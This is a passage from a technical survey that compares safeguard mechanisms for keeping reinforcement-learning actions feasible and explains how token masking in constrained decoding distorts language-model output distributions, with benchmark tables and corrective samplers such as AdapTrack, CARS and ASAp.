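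Sharp corners also slow these samplers down. The *ball walk* proposes a random point within a small distance of the current one and doesn't move if the proposal is infeasible. At the corner of a 20-dimensional cube, only about one proposal in a million lies inside the cube. *Efficient computation of the volume of a polytope in high-dimensions* (2022) notes that hit-and-run mixes faster than the ball walk but can also get stuck in corners. Hamiltonian samplers, which move along curved paths and bounce off the boundary, don't get stuck there, but finding where each path meets the boundary takes more computation.

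For equality constraints, a program can draw a random point and use an optimiser to move it onto the feasible set. *Factored Task and Motion Planning with Combined Optimization, Sampling and Learning* (2024) does this for robot manipulation and warns that the optimiser may fail unless the random point is close to a solution. *NLP Sampling* (2024) combines optimisation with random walks, and tests the combinations on problems such as placing the hand of a seven-jointed arm at a given point.

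If the feasible set consists of separate regions, a walk that takes small steps stays in the region where it started. Several walks from different starting points can cover more regions, but as *Manifold Sampling via Entropy Maximization* (2026) explains, these local walks can't determine how much probability each region should have. A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side might then choose a side based on where the sampler started rather than on its policy. Independent draws from the policy would sample each side in the right proportion, but only if Z is large enough for some draws to be feasible.

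## Which mechanism does best when several are tested on the same task?

Researchers usually test a new method against a few rivals on tasks they choose themselves, so results from different papers are hard to combine. Krasowski and colleagues made the first broad comparison of replacement, projection and masking, using the same safe states for all three. Their replacement method drew a random safe action. The two tasks were balancing a pendulum, which has one action coordinate, and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane, which has two. They trained five algorithms with ten seeds each: PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, TD3, SAC and DQN (Q-learning with a deep network).

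None of the safeguards allowed a violation. On the pendulum, most combinations scored about the same, so the evidence comes mainly from the quadrotor. The table gives the quadrotor's final scores, with those closer to zero being better.

| Mechanism | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
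| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.15 |

With SAC, replacement scored −0.15 and projection −0.20. Replacement did best on average, but projection beat it with continuous PPO and masking beat it with TD3. Some gaps are small compared with the spread. With discrete PPO, for example, all three mechanisms had standard deviations of about 0.15.

Replacement also intervened less often than projection, on 5% of steps versus 52% with SAC and 12% versus 26% with TD3. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that an action on the edge of the safe set often leads to a state with few safe actions, so after a few unsafe proposals in a row, projection can have very few safe actions left. A random safe action usually lies further inside the set. They suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the boundary.

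A fixed fallback controller was less consistent than random replacement. It did better with continuous PPO (−0.27) but worse with discrete PPO (−0.34), TD3 (−0.26) and SAC (−0.21).

### Which action should the algorithm learn from?

When a safeguard changes an action, the program has to decide what to record for training. Suppose the cart's reward is −(force − 1.7)², the policy proposes −2, and the safeguard replaces it with 1.4. The reward is −0.09. With a penalty of 1 for triggering the safeguard, there are four ways to record the step:

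| What the program records | Force | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −2 | −0.09 |
| Proposed action with penalty | −2 | −1.09 |
| Executed action | 1.4 | −0.09 |
| Both | −2 and 1.4 | −1.09 and −0.09 |

On-policy algorithms are designed for actions drawn from the current policy. The force of −2 was drawn from that policy, but 1.4 was not. The scores of the policy's own draws average zero, so a constant error in the critic's estimate cancels out. Under uniform replacement, the executed forces have an average score of 1.48, so the same error pushes the policy's mean up or down.

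An off-policy critic can learn from actions the policy didn't choose, so the executed action is valid training data. But a critic trained only on executed actions learns nothing about the infeasible actions the policy proposes.

The next table averages the quadrotor scores over the two versions of PPO and over the three off-policy algorithms.

| What the program records | Replacement, PPO | Replacement, off-policy | Projection, PPO | Projection, off-policy |
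|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.26 | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.20 | −0.14 | −0.29 | −0.15 |
| Executed action | −0.43 | −0.13 | −0.44 | −0.15 |
| Both | −0.37 | −0.15 | −0.37 | −0.15 |

Krasowski and colleagues conclude that learning from executed actions helps under projection and hurts under replacement, which usually changes the action more. In the final scores, however, the effect depends more on the algorithm than on the mechanism. Learning from executed actions made PPO much worse under both mechanisms and hardly affected the off-policy algorithms under replacement. Krasowski and colleagues recommend learning from executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

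They recommend using the penalty wherever possible because it gave the best average for both mechanisms. However, the average gain for replacement came almost entirely from continuous PPO, which improved from −0.39 to −0.28. The penalty also made some policies depend far less on the safeguard. With discrete PPO, the share of steps that needed a projection fell from 46% to 2%.

This benchmark used a constant penalty. Markgraf and colleagues cite later work, including experiments on a real quadrotor, in which a penalty proportional to the size of the correction often did better than a constant penalty or no penalty.

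### Thirteen ways to keep a robot's actions feasible

*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 variants of TD3 and SAC on four simulated robots with limits on joint torques or power, using ten seeds each. All the variants used projection or another map onto the feasible set, so the benchmark doesn't show how well replacement or Lagrange multipliers work.

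Two of the maps move actions along a ray towards the centre c of the feasible set. *Alpha-projection* leaves feasible actions alone and stops an infeasible one as soon as it reaches the set. *Radial squashing* moves every action:

a′ = c + tanh(‖a − c‖ / ‖b − c‖) · (b − c)

Here b is the point where the ray from c through a leaves the set. For the cart, radial squashing turns 1.7 into 1.69 and 0 into 1.002. It never blocks the gradient completely, but at a draw of 0 it lets only about 1% through.

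The table shows average rewards with TD3 for one of the stricter limits on each robot.

| TD3 variant | Reacher | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, critic learns from executed action | −4.7 | 6,062 | 987 | 856 |
| Projection, critic learns from proposed action | 17.8 | 8,255 | 3,179 | 3,959 |
| The same with a penalty | 19.7 | 8,475 | 3,261 | 4,102 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 19.7 | 6,213 | 1,785 | 3,408 |
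| Alpha-projection | 18.5 | 9,165 | 3,260 | 3,377 |
| Radial squashing | 18.8 | 8,736 | 3,251 | 3,467 |

The first row uses essentially the same arrangement as TD3 with projection and recorded executed actions in the earlier benchmark. There, recording executed actions scored slightly better than recording proposed ones. Here, it failed badly on three robots, although the gap was small under some looser limits. Recording only executed actions can therefore hurt an off-policy algorithm too.

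Lin and colleagues had found that Frank-Wolfe updates did far better than projection on Half Cheetah. Kasaura and colleagues used the same limit and got a similar score for Frank-Wolfe, but projection did much better when the critic learned from proposed actions. They point out that earlier papers had used the weaker version of projection as their baseline.

The suggested starting point is SAC with the projection in the environment, with or without a penalty. It was among the top three methods under most limits, is easy to implement and runs quickly. With the penalty, it scored 9,973 on the Half Cheetah task, the highest score for that task in the table.

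### Comparisons since 2023

The mechanism that performs best early in training may not perform best later. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) trained PPO to control heating and ventilation in buildings. The policy had to keep each zone within a temperature band while limiting energy costs and carbon emissions. The table gives the average loss per step, multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better.

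| Training steps | 50,000 | 400,000 | 1.2 million | 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 92 | 50 | 49 | 47 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 93 | 47 | 38 | 28 |
| Projection | 61 | 44 | 40 | 57 |

Projection used a thermal model to find actions that would keep the temperature in the band, so it avoided nearly all discomfort from the start. At the first evaluation, the other two methods had about 150 times as much discomfort. But after 1.3 million steps, the projected policy began to use more energy in both runs that continued that far.

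Chen and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest the cause is that PPO credits the proposed action while the building receives the projected one. This mismatch alone should not bias the gradient, as Gros and colleagues showed for policies that draw their actions at random, but action aliasing could still make the updates noisy. Kasaura and colleagues would have missed a late decline like this because they scored the best version of each policy from its training run.

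The fixed penalty failed even though its weight was about four times what was needed to meet the requirement. A planner that used the thermal model and a large enough penalty met the comfort requirement as well as a planner with a hard limit did, so the penalised objective was sound, but PPO didn't find its optimum. Chen and colleagues suspect that one reward shared by all zones gave the policy too little information about which zone caused a violation.

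The planner with the hard limit also beat every learned policy. Its loss on the contest's hidden test buildings was 0.012, compared with 0.035 for the best PPO policy. *Planning or Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in maintenance scheduling, where masking reduced failures more than larger failure penalties did, especially with PPO, but neither method consistently matched the zero failures of planning and a simple heuristic.

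Replacement can do badly when the substitute action is poor. On a robot-arm task, *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* replaced infeasible actions with a null action, and PPO learned almost nothing at first, presumably because the arm rarely moved. Resampling learned faster than plain PPO at first but then became unstable, probably because the program computed PPO's probability ratio without correcting for the rejected draws. Projection and a learned map onto the feasible set did much better than replacement or resampling. The learned map did slightly better than projection, and adding replacement as a backup gave the best performance with no violations.

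*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* also compares projection and the ray mask directly, using an algorithm that trains through a differentiable simulator. Both reduced performance when the best action was safe, projection more so. Adding a loss term that penalizes corrections mostly helped both. A version of the ray mask that uses the hyperbolic tangent, as radial squashing does, converged slightly more steadily than projection on the balancing tasks but produced clearly worse policies.

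### Why masking lost in 2023 and did better later

In 2024, masks clearly beat replacement in two of the four tasks that Stolz and colleagues tested. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites the 2023 benchmark for the view that replacement performs best.

The main difference is the shape of the masks. Krasowski and colleagues squeezed the action range into a box with separate limits for each coordinate and the same centre as the action space. Suppose two thrusts can each range from −1 to 1 and are safe if they differ by at most 0.2. The safe strip has an area of 0.76, but the largest box that fits has an area of 0.04, so the mask would remove about 95% of the safe actions, including full thrust on both motors. Stolz and colleagues used sets that can follow a slanted strip like this one.

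The choice of algorithm can't explain the improvement, because Stolz and colleagues used continuous PPO, the algorithm with which the box mask scored worst in Krasowski and colleagues' comparison. The box mask did well there with TD3, but averaging over five algorithms hid that result. Tuning may have contributed to the improvement. Stolz and colleagues ran 50 tuning trials for each mask on each task, whereas Krasowski and colleagues list one group of settings per algorithm and task for all the mechanisms.

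The two sets of results also conflict less than they first appear to. The newer masks did clearly best only on the navigation and walking-robot tasks, which the 2023 benchmark did not include. The feasible sets may have differed in size too. Krasowski and colleagues report the safe set's size only relative to its size when the system is at rest in its target state, so we can't match the tasks by feasible mass.

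### What the benchmarks leave out

No comparison includes all the leading methods. Hung and colleagues, for example, did not test ARAM against replacement or the ray mask.

The tasks are also small. The 2023 quadrotor has six state variables and two action coordinates, and Krasowski and colleagues write that their description of the safe set would take too much computation for larger systems. The robots in Kasaura and colleagues' benchmark have at most six action coordinates. These results are weak evidence of how the mechanisms would compare on a robot with dozens of joints, or on a task where only one random draw in a million is feasible.

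Most of the benchmarks also give the safeguard a correct description of what is feasible. Krasowski and colleagues added random disturbances but gave the safeguard their bounds. In the building experiments, the program had to estimate the thermal model as it ran, so projection could guarantee only that the predicted temperature met the constraints. A Lagrange multiplier needs no such model, so the ranking could change on a system that engineers understand poorly.

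Learning curves usually plot performance against environment steps, so they don't show how long each step takes. Kasaura and colleagues found optimisation layers too slow to run at the usual batch size on three of their four robots. When they cut the batch to 16 samples for every method, the layers did not clearly beat the simpler methods. Alpha-projection and radial squashing, when used with SAC, took 140% to 150% longer to run in the environment than penalised projection. If the simulator is fast, an engineer might get a better policy by using penalised projection and spending the saved time on more training.

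## Why does masking tokens change what a language model writes?

For a single action, masking and resampling give the same distribution. But a language model's output comes from hundreds of draws, and a rule such as "the output must be a valid program" applies to all of them together. Masking each token gives a different distribution from discarding invalid texts and starting again.

Constrained decoding starts from a formal description of the valid texts. This can be a *grammar*, a set of rules that generates every valid text, or a *schema*, which lists the fields a data record must contain and the type of each. Before each token, an engine finds the tokens that leave at least one valid completion. The decoding program masks all other tokens and rescales the probabilities of the allowed ones so that they sum to 1. The feasible mass of that step is the total probability of the allowed tokens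 before rescaling. If the schema requires a whole number, the model can write "14" but not "fourteen".

### How engines find the permitted tokens

*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) describes the usual design of a constrained decoding engine. For simple patterns, such as dates, the engine follows a finite-state automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves from one to the next with each permitted character. Nested brackets need a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to track which brackets are still open.

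Tokens don't line up with the units of the grammar, which complicates masking. In a game script, the two characters "({" may be one token, although the bracket ends one unit and the brace begins the next. An engine that handles one unit at a time would forbid this token and force the model to write the characters as separate tokens, which it rarely does. *Token healing* avoids this problem. After accepting the bracket, the engine removes the bracket's token and requires the next token to start with a bracket, so the model can choose "({" again.

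The engine also has to be fast, since a vocabulary can contain over a hundred thousand tokens. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) works out in advance which sequences of grammar units the tokens can produce. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) finds the permitted tokens in one pass through the stack, and reports speeds close to those of unconstrained generation. The way the grammar is written can also affect speed. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that two grammars that allow the same texts always give the same mask. But if the engine keeps track of every possible parse, one grammar may need constant work per token while the other needs work that grows with the square of the text's length.

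### Masking each token or conditioning on the whole text

Suppose a model starts 90% of its texts with token A and 10% with token B. Without a mask, 1% of the texts that start with A end up valid, compared with 90% of those that start with B. The mask permits both tokens because either can lead to a valid text, so A still starts 90% of the masked texts.

Suppose the model writes 1,000 texts freely and we keep the valid ones. Of the 900 texts that start with A, 9 are valid, compared with 90 of the 100 that start with B. A therefore begins 9 of the 99 valid texts, or about 9%. Resampling whole texts gives this 9% but takes about ten attempts per valid text. When we resample one token at a time, 90% of texts start with A, the same as with masking.

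The mask allows a token if any valid ending can follow it, however unlikely the model is to write that ending. Once the model has chosen A, the mask forces it to write an ending that it would otherwise write only once in a hundred times.

To see the size of the effect in general, let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the feasible masses at each step of a valid text y. Masking divides the probability of each token by the feasible mass of its step, so

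P_mask(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

Correct conditioning divides the probability of every valid text by the same number, the probability that a freely written text is valid. It therefore preserves the relative probabilities of valid texts. Masking does not. For two valid texts y and y′, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, derive

P_mask(y) / P_mask(y′) = [P(y) / P(y′)] · [(Z′₁ · Z′₂ · …) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · …)]

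If A and B each have one valid ending of a single token, the feasible masses are 1 and 0.01 for the first text and 1 and 0.9 for the second. The last factor is 0.9/0.01 = 90, so masking turns correct odds of 1 to 10 for the first text into odds of 9 to 1.

Moderate distortions at each step can compound into a large one. Suppose a model picks each of five bits at random, and the valid strings are 00000 and anything that starts with 1. There are 17 valid strings, so 00000 should appear one time in 17. Under the mask it appears half the time, because a first 0 forces all the others. Each of the last four zeros has a feasible mass of 1/2, so the mask doubles its probability, and the four doublings make 00000 16 times too likely relative to any other valid string.

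### Expected future grammaticality

To condition correctly, the program needs the probability that the model, writing freely from a given beginning, will finish with a valid text. Park and colleagues named this quantity *expected future grammaticality* in 2024. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, write it as c and give the correct probability of the next token v after a prefix x:

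P(v | x, valid) = P(v | x) · c(x followed by v) / c(x)

In the example, c is 0.099 at the start and 0.01 after A, so the correct probability of A is 0.9 · 0.01 / 0.099, or about 9%. In reinforcement learning terms, c is the value of a prefix when the reward is 1 for a valid text and 0 for an invalid one. Masking amounts to replacing c with 1 wherever it is above zero and then renormalising.

Computing c exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is intractable for most grammars. Corrective samplers estimate c or work without it, and training with the mask applied may make valid continuations more likely.

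Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, point out that masking gives, at each step, the distribution over permitted tokens that is closest to the model's own. They measure closeness by KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. But making the smallest change at each step doesn't minimize the change to the distribution over whole texts. In the A/B example, the masked distribution over whole texts has a divergence of 4.16 from the model's, compared with 2.31 for the correct one. Reddy and colleagues call the larger figure the "projection tax", but only the excess over 2.31 is distortion, because any method that always produces valid text has a divergence of at least 2.31.

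### When masking is harmless

Alpay and Senturk prove that masking gives the correct distribution at a step exactly when every permitted token has the same c. Otherwise, the KL divergence at that step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest c to the smallest.

A low feasible mass therefore does not by itself indicate distortion. If every valid text must start with a brace and the model gives that brace a probability of only 0.001, the factor of 0.001 appears in the product for every valid text and cancels from the ratio.

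Masking also changes little when the model already follows the format. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked four models to label film reviews as positive or negative. Restricting the output to those two words left the accuracy of three models unchanged and raised the fourth's from 94.6% to 94.8%. When the prompt still asked for those words but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "good" and "bad", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points.

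### Wrong functions, biased samples and runaway numbers

Li and colleagues show the distortion in a programming task. A user of version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine learning library, wants the rank of a matrix. The model assigns the highest probability, 57%, to *matrix_rank*, a function that this version no longer has. The second most likely function, *linalg.matrix_rank*, is correct and has a probability of 19%. Another function, *matrix_power*, computes something else and has a probability of only 0.2%.

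The mask permits the token "matrix" because *matrix_power* starts with it, and the model chooses that token 60% of the time. It would then continue with "rank" more than 99% of the time, but the mask blocks this and leaves "power" as the most likely ending. The masked model writes *matrix_power* 58% of the time and the correct function only 20%.

Distortion also matters when a user needs varied samples, as in fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running software on many generated inputs. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write test scripts for the SQLite database engine. Only 2 of 500 scripts were valid without a mask, while every script was valid with one. But drawing more masked scripts brought their distribution no closer to the correct one, because masking introduces a bias that doesn't average out. Fuzzers that started from corrected samples consistently covered more of the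 tested code.

A mask can also keep a model from stopping. Suppose a field accepts any whole number and the model has written "42". It gives "km" a probability of 0.98, another digit 0.015 and the closing brace 0.005. The mask removes "km", which raises the probability of another digit to 0.75. If these proportions persist, the model adds three wrong digits on average. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, it adds digits until it reaches the length limit.

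Text cut off at the token limit is incomplete and usually invalid, so a mask guarantees validity only for texts that finish. Nguyen and colleagues tested masking on answers in JSON, a common format for data records. On one task, 6% of Qwen3.5-27B's masked outputs still failed to parse, and on another, 12% of Qwen3.5-2B's did. Most of these outputs probably ran out of tokens.

### Going back with AdapTrack

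A programmer who discovered that *matrix_rank* no longer existed would delete "matrix" and start again. AdapTrack does the same with a calculated probability. It keeps an estimate of c for every prefix it has visited, and assumes that c is 1 for permitted prefixes it hasn't explored. One round works as follows:

1. Extend the current text by one permitted token, and record how much probability the mask removed.
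2. Use this to lower the estimates of c for all the earlier prefixes of the text.
3. Recompute the probability of each earlier token from the new estimates.
4. Keep each token with a probability equal to its new probability divided by its old one. Otherwise, replace it with a different token and continue from there.

In the A/B example, suppose the model starts with A. At the next mask, only 1% of the probability after A is valid. AdapTrack sets c to 1 for B, which is still unexplored, so the probability of A falls from 0.9 to 0.009 / 0.109, or 0.083. AdapTrack then keeps A 9% of the time and otherwise switches to B. After it checks B the same way, A begins 9% of the finished texts, as it should. In the PyTorch example, the probability of "matrix" falls from 60% to 0.55%, so AdapTrack goes back about 99% of the time.

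Li and colleagues prove that the sequences explored during a search keep the relative probabilities that the model gives them. They also tested the method on code. In one test, they asked for 419 TensorFlow functions that TensorFlow 2 keeps only under longer names. In another, they used 1,000 real files that call such functions. The other tests used two general programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, translated into TypeScript, with a mask that permits only programs with consistent data types. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5 Coder 7B with one greedy attempt per problem.

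| Test | No mask | Mask | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed functions | 7.2 | 18.4 | 54.9 |
| Real files | 21.7 | 35.6 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval | 65.4 | 64.2 | 69.2 |
| MBPP | 66.9 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

The first two tests were designed to favour AdapTrack, since the model's preferred name often leads to a dead end or a wrong function. The gains on ordinary programs were much smaller. With StarCoder2 7B on MBPP, AdapTrack scored 54.4%, compared with 52.1% for masking and 56.7% for unmasked generation. Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall against unmasked generation to the type checker, which wrongly rejects some correct programs.

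On formal-language tasks with Mistral 7B, AdapTrack reduced the KL divergence from the correct distribution by 2.1 when the model wrote string functions and by 3.0 when it parsed sentences. The reduction was only 0.1 for loop invariants (conditions that stay true throughout a program's loop), perhaps because the mask removed a similar share of the probability on every path.

AdapTrack called the language model about 60% more often than plain masking did on the renamed functions, and about 20% more often when the old names were still valid. Going back at most eight tokens gave nearly all of the benefit.

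### Does a required format make answers worse?

A model can also do worse in a required format for reasons unrelated to the gap between masking and correct conditioning. Reddy and colleagues separated the effect of the mask from that of the prompt on MATH500, a set of competition math problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models of different sizes. In the last column, the model writes an unconstrained draft, then produces the masked answer with the draft in its context.

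| Model size | Plain prompt | Prompt describes format | Same prompt, mask | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14 billion | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Describing the format lowered scores by at most 5 points, and applying the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to low feasible mass, meaning that the model gave little probability to the tokens the mask allowed, but one of their examples suggests a simpler cause. When the masked model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a format with only an answer field, it wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it could write a draft first, it gave the correct answer, 14. The mask had left no room to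 work out the answer. Conditioning correctly on the format would probably not have helped, because the model would still have had to answer before doing any working.

By contrast, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that most of the drop in scores came from asking for a format rather than from the mask. Across six open-weight models tested on mathematics, science and logic in four formats, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Their models reasoned inside the formatted output, which may be why the mask did less harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with a format than without one, whether or not a mask enforced it. GPT-5.4 nano also did well with masked JSON, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points with masked XML, another data format.

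Nguyen and colleagues argue that masking helps. With the same prompt and expected format, it matched or improved accuracy across their models. When models reasoned freely before a masked answer, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 90.4% to 93.9% on school mathematics problems, and Llama 3 8B from 74.7% to 77.8%. Some of the larger gains reflect strict scoring. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% when it had to reason inside JSON, because almost none of its unmasked outputs parsed. Even correct JSON failed the scoring if the model had wrapped it in code-block markers.

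Other gains came from information about the answer in the mask. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. Masking for format alone left Llama 3 8B at 53.6%, but a mask that required exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. For example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the mask made it add the missing letter.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed piece of reasoning, masking never lowers the probability of a correct answer in the required format. This is because the formula for P_mask divides by feasible masses, which can only raise a probability. But masking can still distort the probabilities severely. In the A/B example, if the text that starts with B is the correct one, masking raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.10, while correct conditioning would raise it to 0.91. In the proof, a correct answer in any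 other format also counts as wrong, whereas Lee and colleagues gave credit for such answers.

How much a required format lowers accuracy also depends on the model. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, mostly requested JSON through the prompt, without a mask. On hard competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7% in JSON and 89.3% in free text, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% in free text to 52.5% in JSON, largely because its answers hit the length limit. Fan's format required several sections, including a check of each step, which probably explains why Lee and colleagues saw no such drop for Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell 28 points even with four times the token limit. When Fan forced it to answer through a function call, it wrote only the call's arguments, with no reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

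Letting the model reason before the format applies recovers much of the loss. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) does this in a single pass by switching the mask on only after the model produces a trigger token. In Fan's tests, Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss when it reasoned first. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, drafting first recovered nearly all of the loss from masking for the smallest model, but only a third for the 7-billion-parameter model and about half for the largest.

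## How can valid text be sampled without distorting the model?

*Whole-output rejection* is the simplest way to avoid the distortion. The model writes without a mask, and if the finished text is invalid, the program discards it and the model starts again. This is exact because valid texts keep their relative probabilities under the model, but it is slow for long texts. If each of 100 steps has a 95% chance of being valid, only 0.6% of texts pass, so a valid one takes 169 attempts on average. Abandoning each attempt at its first error shortens the average attempt to 20 steps, but a valid text still takes about 3,400 steps, compared with 100 under a mask.

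The program would need no rejections if it had c, the probability that unconstrained generation from a given prefix produces a valid text. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that no general shortcut for computing such probabilities is likely to exist, even if the only rule is that the text must end after a fixed number of tokens. The proof constructs a model that generates random bits, which stand for true and false values in a logical formula. The text ends there if those values make the formula true, and otherwise continues for one more bit. The probability of the shorter length is therefore the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, and nobody knows a fast way to count those. This is a worst case, so a good estimate may still be possible for an ordinary model and grammar.

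### Remembering failed prefixes with CARS

Plain rejection can repeat the same mistake in every attempt. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, store the mistakes in a *trie*, a tree in which every path from the root spells out a prefix. One round of their method, CARS, works as follows:

1. The model writes a text without a mask, except that the program has already removed the probability of every prefix in the trie.
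2. For each position in the text, up to the first error if there is one, the program looks up all the forbidden next tokens and adds them to the trie, including those the model didn't choose.
3. It subtracts their probability from the shorter prefixes that lead to them.
4. It returns the text if it is valid and discards it otherwise.

In the example model, 90% of texts start with A, and 1% of those are valid. The other 10% start with B, and 90% of those are valid, so 9.9% of attempts succeed at first. If the first attempt starts with A and fails at the next token, CARS removes every forbidden token after A. Those tokens hold 0.9 · 0.99 = 0.891 of the total probability. The valid texts still hold 0.099 of the remaining 0.109, so the success rate rises to 91%.

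CARS is exact from the first text. Removing invalid texts raises the probability of every other text by the same factor, so 9% of accepted texts start with A in every round. The success rate never falls, and Parys and colleagues prove that, on average, later attempts remove no more probability than earlier ones. The program can therefore stop updating the trie after a while without losing much.

CARS was tested with Llama 3.1 8B on writing seed files for fuzzing. The table shows how many texts the model generated to get 100 valid ones when the prompt did not include the grammar. The numbers in brackets are the lines of code that a fuzzer covered in an hour from those seeds.

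| Method | JSON | SQL scripts | XML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 100 (2,870) | 100 (20,726) | 100 (7,117) |
| Whole-output rejection | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | over 2,000 |
| Rejection, first token masked | 601 (3,120) | 1,960 (22,223) | 893 (7,966) |
| CARS | 130 (3,230) | 1,004 (22,456) | 440 (7,984) |
| Markov chain, 10 steps | 1,000 (3,100) | 1,000 (21,041) | 1,000 (7,964) |

All the corrected samplers covered more code than masking did, but the differences among them are less meaningful. Masking only the first token is also exact if the sampler accounts for the probability that the mask removes, so that method and CARS draw from the same distribution. Their 110-line difference in coverage on JSON must therefore be due to chance, and CARS's lead over the Markov chain on JSON is hardly larger.

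When the prompt included the SQL grammar, CARS failed to produce 100 valid scripts in 2,000 attempts, while masking only the first token produced 100 in about 1,560. This doesn't fit the theory, because CARS removes everything that the simpler method removes and so should succeed at least as often.

In a test that generated molecules from three chemical classes, CARS needed an average of 183 texts to produce 100 valid molecules, while rejection needed 793. Nearly all of the saving came from the acrylates, where CARS needed 277 texts and rejection needed about 2,100. Chemistry software could parse 87% of the molecules from CARS and 70% of those from masking, and the two sets were similarly diverse.

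Rejection is already practical when the model usually follows the format. On 1,034 database questions from the Spider benchmark, whole-output rejection averaged 2.06 generated texts per question and CARS averaged 1.11. The SQL queries gave the right result 57.6% of the time with whole-output rejection and 57.8% with CARS, compared with 52.5% with masking.

The trie's updates and lookups took only about 4% of the running time. Its median memory use was 431 megabytes, but one satellite-planning task needed 285 gigabytes.

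### Estimating future validity with ASAp

CARS still discards texts. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that uses similar bookkeeping without rejection, called *adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures* (ASAp). ASAp applies the mask while sampling every text, so all of them are valid, and uses each one to improve its estimates of c for the next.

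Like AdapTrack, ASAp starts with an estimate of 1 for every permitted prefix, but it uses its updated estimates for the next text, whereas AdapTrack goes back within the current one. After each text, ASAp updates the estimates for its prefixes, working backwards from the end. The new estimate for a prefix is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the token's probability times the estimate for the prefix with that token added, with forbidden tokens counted as 0. In the A/B example, if the first text starts with A, the second starts with A only 8% of the time, close to the correct 9%.

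ASAp is exact only in the limit. Park and colleagues prove that its estimates never fall below the true c and converge to it as the number of texts grows. Before then, a new sample can move the distribution further from the correct one. Suppose the model starts 90% of its texts with A and 10% with B, and 1% of each group is valid. The correct share of A among valid texts is then 90%, which masking already gives. After one text that starts with A, ASAp lowers the estimate for A but not for B, and the share of A drops to 8%. With a large grammar, ASAp keeps moving to unexplored prefixes because their estimates are still too high.

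Park and colleagues generated 2,000 texts with Mistral 7B for each of 36 problems in program synthesis and sentence parsing. On one problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12. On another, ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363, because the mask's bias happened to favour the most likely answer. On some problems, ASAp's distribution had barely improved after 2,000 texts. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. If there are very many different errors, ASAp has to encounter each one and is hardly faster than rejection.

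A program can also learn to predict c before generation begins. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) trains a small classifier on 1,000 unmasked texts per grammar. The classifier takes the state of the grammar engine and a candidate next token, and estimates the probability that the finished text will be valid. During generation, the program multiplies each permitted token's probability by this estimate. The result is approximate, and generating more texts doesn't make it exact, because prefixes that leave the engine in the same state can have different chances of ending up valid.

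On 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, again with Mistral 7B, the classifier reduced the average KL divergence from the correct distribution to 0.04, compared with 0.16 for masking and 0.35 for ASAp after 100 texts. It took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. The classifier also improved on masking for three of four SQL queries. With the full SQL grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for one text. However, the classifier needs valid examples. If only one unconstrained text in 100,000 is valid, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none.

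### Weighting masked texts

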